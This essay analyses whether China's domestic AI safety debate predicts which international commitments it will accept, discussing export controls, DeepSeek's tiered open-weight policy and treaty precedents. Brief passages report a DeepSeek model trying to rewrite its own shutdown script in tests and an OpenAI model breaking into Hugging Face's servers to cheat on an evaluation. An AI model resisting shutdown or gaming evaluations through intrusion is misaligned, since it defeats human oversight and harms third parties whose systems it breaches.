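Sharing scientific knowledge has been fairly easy. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, whose lead writer, Stephen Clare, told China Daily that it was meant to build "a shared evidence base" for decisions about AI. China nominated Zeng Yi to the advisory panel for the report's first full edition. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, all 193 members of the United Nations could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026, which drew on a report by a new scientific panel. These exchanges deal mostly with published research, and none requires a government to reveal what its companies' unreleased models can do, the information that would help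 most in an emergency.

China is keen on international technical standards, but their purpose is often compatibility rather than safety. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonised standards and interoperability as two of the new organisation's main functions. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* shows that the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group to which China belongs, has adopted very similar language on coordinating rules and standards, provided that national sovereignty is respected. A common data format, for example, helps a Kazakh hospital use a Chinese model but does not help anyone find out whether the model can design a pathogen.

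Yao Xu and colleagues see safety tests and incident reporting as a good place to start because they are less politically sensitive than most other subjects. They also want countries to draw red lines around intolerable risks, including the systemic loss of control of highly autonomous systems, and to begin with "reciprocal" restraints on cross-border dangers such as cyberattacks and the misuse of models. The proposal comes from university researchers and goes well beyond what the Chinese government has offered, but they presented it at the government's own conference.

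China's record of commitments is weakest on verification. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's promises, followed by a global alert system. But as a company executive, Amodei could not make China an offer on behalf of the United States, whose president opposed global control of AI. The ban would also be the easy part of the plan, because China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, and that treaty already forbids such weapons whether or not AI helps to make them. The treaty has no inspection system, however.

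An agreement to limit development would be even harder because inspectors might need to see how much computing power a laboratory was using and what its unreleased models could do. China's insistence on national sovereignty and American fears of espionage could both be serious obstacles. Magliveras sees no discussion at the United Nations of a treaty to regulate AI, so Chinese diplomats have not yet had to accept or reject one.

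## Does the change in debate predict what China will accept abroad?

No government has asked China to admit AI inspectors or to limit what its laboratories build, so any forecast of its answer has to use indirect evidence. The debate at home is one kind. The inference from it runs like this:

1. Scholars who worry about dangerous AI influence domestic policy.
2. Domestic policy gives the state the capacity to control such AI, and an interest in other countries controlling theirs.
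3. A government with that capacity and interest finds foreign commitments acceptable.

If each of the three steps had a 70 per cent chance of holding, a figure chosen only for illustration, all three would hold about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). China might also accept a commitment for reasons unrelated to its scholars. The debate is therefore a poor guide to what China will accept, though this doesn't make commitments unlikely.

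### How well each step holds

The best evidence that scholars influence policy is that Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative repeated a principle from the science ministry's expert committee almost word for word. The committee, chaired by Xue Lan, had written in 2021 that AI must always be under human control. In 2024 Sheehan took the similar wording as a sign that the top leadership had adopted the principle. He also points out that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, whereas company executives often dominate the American debate. One such adviser, the computer scientist Gao Wen, co-wrote a 2021 paper warning that an "intelligence explosion" would end in catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. When Sheehan wrote, Gao was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI.

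But Gao is a computer scientist and Xue is a policy scholar, while the law journals mostly turned to data and algorithms. The scientists' writing is therefore a better guide than the legal scholarship to whether officials fear loss of control.

Lawyers have played a larger part in the discussion of open-weight models. In May 2026 the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held a round table at which Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to file ordinary open-source technology with the regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not release technology that bears on national security as open source. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, also describe a proposal by the researcher Huang Li to ban the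 release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

By late July a commentary account run by state television was explaining tiered control to the public, and in October two ministries published draft export controls on AI. The inference predicts this order of events. But officials were discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai only about six weeks after the round table, which suggests that they were interested beforehand. The lawyers may have supplied details for a policy that officials already wanted.

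*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) offers a different explanation of domestic policy, which is that it has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China sees its technological and economic position. If this is right, policymakers may listen to a scientist's warning in one phase and ignore the same warning in the next. A forecaster would then need to know how far behind the United States the leadership thinks China is, and even experts disagree about the size of the gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it was two years, while the usual estimate in Silicon Valley that August was about six months.

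Domestic policy has created some capacity, since Chinese companies are used to registering and testing their models and regulators are used to revising the tests. It is less clear that this makes China more interested in foreign commitments. It may make China less interested, because a regulator that checks chatbots for political content has little reason to let foreigners examine the process. The law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries which adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept the standards that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". This gives China a reason to write international standards, but not to accept those written by others.

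The weakest step in the prediction is from concern at home to agreement abroad. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own national security, whatever the other does. On this view, China could become very worried about AI and regulate it strictly, yet sign no international agreement. A government that has already decided to test whether its models can help people make pathogens gains little from promising other countries that it will. It gains when the other side makes the same promise and keeps it. China's willingness to sign therefore depends largely on what Washington offers, which can't be predicted from Chinese law journals.

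### What outside analysts conclude

In 2024 Sheehan saw mounting evidence that China shared Western concerns about extreme risks. Part of the evidence was that the Third Plenum placed its call for AI safety supervision alongside food, drugs and biosecurity, well away from its passage on AI-generated content. But he left open whether China had signed the Bletchley Declaration out of concern or to keep its place in international talks.

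Sheehan also suggested what to watch for next, such as stronger institutions for frontier safety and rules that make developers test for dangerous capabilities. Concern has since advanced much further in speeches and non-binding texts than in institutions or compulsory tests.

MIRI is more hopeful and sees in the record a consistent willingness to engage since at least 2017. Its collection includes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. It also includes a 2023 speech by China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, who said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. However, MIRI was looking for promising statements, and officials made many of these to foreign audiences and gave up almost nothing by doing so. The statements still have some value,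 because an official in Beijing who wants to work on loss of control can now quote Xi in support.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in 2025 that Chinese and Western ideas of safety still differ fundamentally. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge had also contributed to the content-heavy national standard. Colville's team asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek listed none and instead described the government's work favourably. Alibaba's model listed some, along with government initiatives.

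This is good evidence that companies enforce political limits, though they may also test for catastrophic dangers. Colville's warning matters more for what a future agreement covers. A joint standard for "safe AI" in general could give political censorship international approval, but a joint test of whether models help with pathogens would not.

Another view is that talk of safety serves China's diplomatic standing. Cheung and Wang compare the World AI Cooperation Organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China established about a decade earlier to finance development. This time China is offering access to models instead of finance. The desire for standing is a good explanation for why China founds organisations and signs declarations, but it doesn't explain why TC260 keeps listing new dangers in a technical framework that few foreigners read.

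Relief from American chip controls is a less convincing motive, at least for the whole period. The Trump–Xi summit in May 2026 produced an agreement to hold an AI dialogue even though chips were absent from the talks, partly because Beijing had become less anxious for relief, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). But looser controls were reportedly among Xi's main requests that September, so bargaining remains a possible motive. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if China offers safety only in exchange for chips, because a half-hearted concession would not make anyone's models safe.

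Quartz (2026) reported in July that China also wanted the dialogue to be technical rather than political. Technical meetings bring little prestige, which counts against the idea that China wanted the dialogue only for show. But they could help Chinese engineers learn how American laboratories work.

Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead.

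### Would costly acts settle the question?

An official who fears a catastrophe and one who wants praise can give the same speech. They should behave differently when safety requires spending money, giving up secrecy or losing market share, especially if no foreigners are watching.

| Act | If concern is sincere | If safety talk is mostly positioning | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
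| Delay a release | Delays before any harm, including unpublicised ones | Delays that cost little or attract praise | Z.ai held back one model's weights for a time; no publicly known state order to delay a model over catastrophic risk |
| Restrict open weights | Limits based on what a model can do, at home and abroad | Limits on foreigners' access to valuable technology | Draft export controls; a DeepSeek policy for future models |
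| Publish dangerous-capability tests | Regular results, including bad ones | General assurances or flattering results | A state-backed laboratory publishes some; few companies do |
| Admit inspectors | Possible if rivals do the same and secrets stay safe | Refusal, or an offer that rivals are sure to reject | No specific request to accept or refuse |

The draft export controls look like a sacrifice, because open release has won Chinese companies users all over the world. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It would apply to deploying a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but not to foreigners' use of the model through an API, which leaves it on the provider's computers. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export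 Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft is a routine revision and is not aimed at any country.

The API exemption would suit a safety regulator, because the provider can keep its filters running and cut off anyone who misuses the model, but it would also suit an official who only wanted to stop foreigners from copying the technology. The treatment of users in China would help to separate the two motives, since a model that can design a pathogen is as dangerous there as abroad, and export controls do not restrict domestic users. The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that the July discussions also covered technology theft and tougher penalties for it. The controls are therefore better evidence that officials fear losing technology than that they fear losing control of AI.

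Companies also close models for commercial reasons. Alibaba kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed in 2026, then returned to open release with Qwen 3.8. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks business strategy is the most likely reason Alibaba kept the 3.6 model closed.

DeepSeek's new policy is more clearly about catastrophic risk. When the company released its V3.2 model, outsiders could not tell whether it had done any safety testing, a lack of transparency that Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of how it will handle cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains the system. DeepSeek will approve online services and open weights separately, and it will test any model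 it plans to open without the filters that protect its online service. It then puts the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best existing open model. DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** The model equals or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get its ethics committee's approval.
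- **L3:** The model equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if its analysis finds a safety margin below the red line.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, change the version or remove the dangerous capability, according to iFeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The tiers depend on what other companies have done. If a rival openly released a model that was very good at designing pathogens, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1. There is a case for this, because the second model adds less danger once the first is available, but it also lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone else. The strictest tier may rarely apply to a company that trails the best American models.

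DeepSeek has not set fixed numerical limits or promised to publish its full safety analyses. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reports that the company's committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, safety, law and product, and invites outsiders only when necessary. DeepSeek will make a sacrifice under the policy when it holds back a model that it could have released. Two American companies have recently made sacrifices of this kind. Liu reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January.

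The policy came about a week after Concordia AI published a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them. The test probably did not cause the policy, because a week is a short time to write one. European law may have mattered more. DeepSeek's four kinds of risk are almost the same as the four in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and both documents call them "systemic risks". A foreign law can apparently influence a Chinese company even if China's government has not agreed to anything.

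Even if China sacrificed nothing for AI safety, that would not prove its officials are insincere. Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably meet any extraordinary danger first, which would give China time to stop its own releases. Events in July 2026 partly tested this idea. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, and that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then asked the American government to help pace the industry. The Chinese company Moonshot still uploaded the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, a day early. Officials may have been waiting for something worse. This strategy makes sense if the first disaster is small or stays in America, but an escaped model or an engineered virus would reach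 China too.

That month, according to Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026), analysts warned that a regulatory shift on open models might be imminent. In October, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judged that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. Webster suspects that foreigners who keep predicting a clampdown are making the same mistake as the American scholars who spent years asking when China would become a democracy.

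### Gene editing, personal data and chemical weapons

Human gene editing is a close precedent, because Chinese scholars also worried that the technology could do permanent harm. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly condemned him, and Chinese bioethicists called for stricter rules. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. The Civil Code of 2020 requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. Implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China since March 2021.

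China made no comparable promise abroad. A Chinese bioethicist sat on the World Health Organization committee that published a framework for gene editing in 2021, but that framework is voluntary. The main treaty against heritable genetic changes is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention. China has not joined it, though neither have Britain and Germany. The scholars' alarm was a good sign of stricter law at home, at least after a scandal, but it was little use for predicting treaties, partly because there was no global treaty to join, just as there is none for AI today.

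China did accept an international duty to protect personal data. In November 2020, the year before its long-delayed privacy law took effect, it signed the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among fifteen Asia-Pacific countries. The agreement requires every member to have laws that protect the personal information of people who use online commerce. But China joined for the sake of trade and was already planning such a law, and members can't use the agreement's dispute procedure to enforce the chapter on online commerce. An early AI commitment could easily be similar, with China promising something it already plans to do and other countries having no formal way to enforce the promise.

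China has sometimes admitted international inspectors despite concerns about sovereignty. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants under that treaty. The same rules bind the United States, and the inspectors have lists of chemicals to look for. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent list for AI. The precedent also does not show that scholarly debate predicts what China will accept, since its decision to ratify probably owed far more to arms-control diplomacy than to its law journals.

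### Talks, standards and inspectors

China is clearly ready to talk. It announced the AI dialogue after the May 2026 summit, when Washington had issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Bessent, the American treasury secretary, as saying the aim was a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which both governments have obvious reasons to want. The two governments have not yet produced much of a procedure. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

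The Chinese debate best predicts what China will accept on technical standards, because researchers in both countries already test for some of the same dangers. Sheehan thinks the most useful exchange would be about how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. Such exchanges can also help a rival build better AI, but he would accept that if the balance were right, for example if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear explosions. Standards for particular tests would also avoid most of the trouble with the word anquan, since both sides would know what they were measuring.

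The debate is least useful for predicting whether China would accept international verification. The scholars' draft laws would let Chinese regulators inspect Chinese companies, but the regulators could do so without sharing the results with foreigners. An analysis published by Fudan University explains that a pause of the kind Anthropic has discussed would require effective verification and the participation of both the United States and China. It also describes the proposal as part of Anthropic's long effort to build a safety narrative, so readers who accept that description may not want to open Chinese laboratories to inspection on Anthropic's advice.

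For now, foreigners can examine the best Chinese open models without Beijing's permission. Webster cites an American and British government analysis that found Kimi K3 and other recent Chinese models well behind the top American ones at hacking. It also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyberattacks. If China's export controls prevent the release of its most capable models abroad, outside testers could lose access to the weights, and governments would have to ask Beijing for access.
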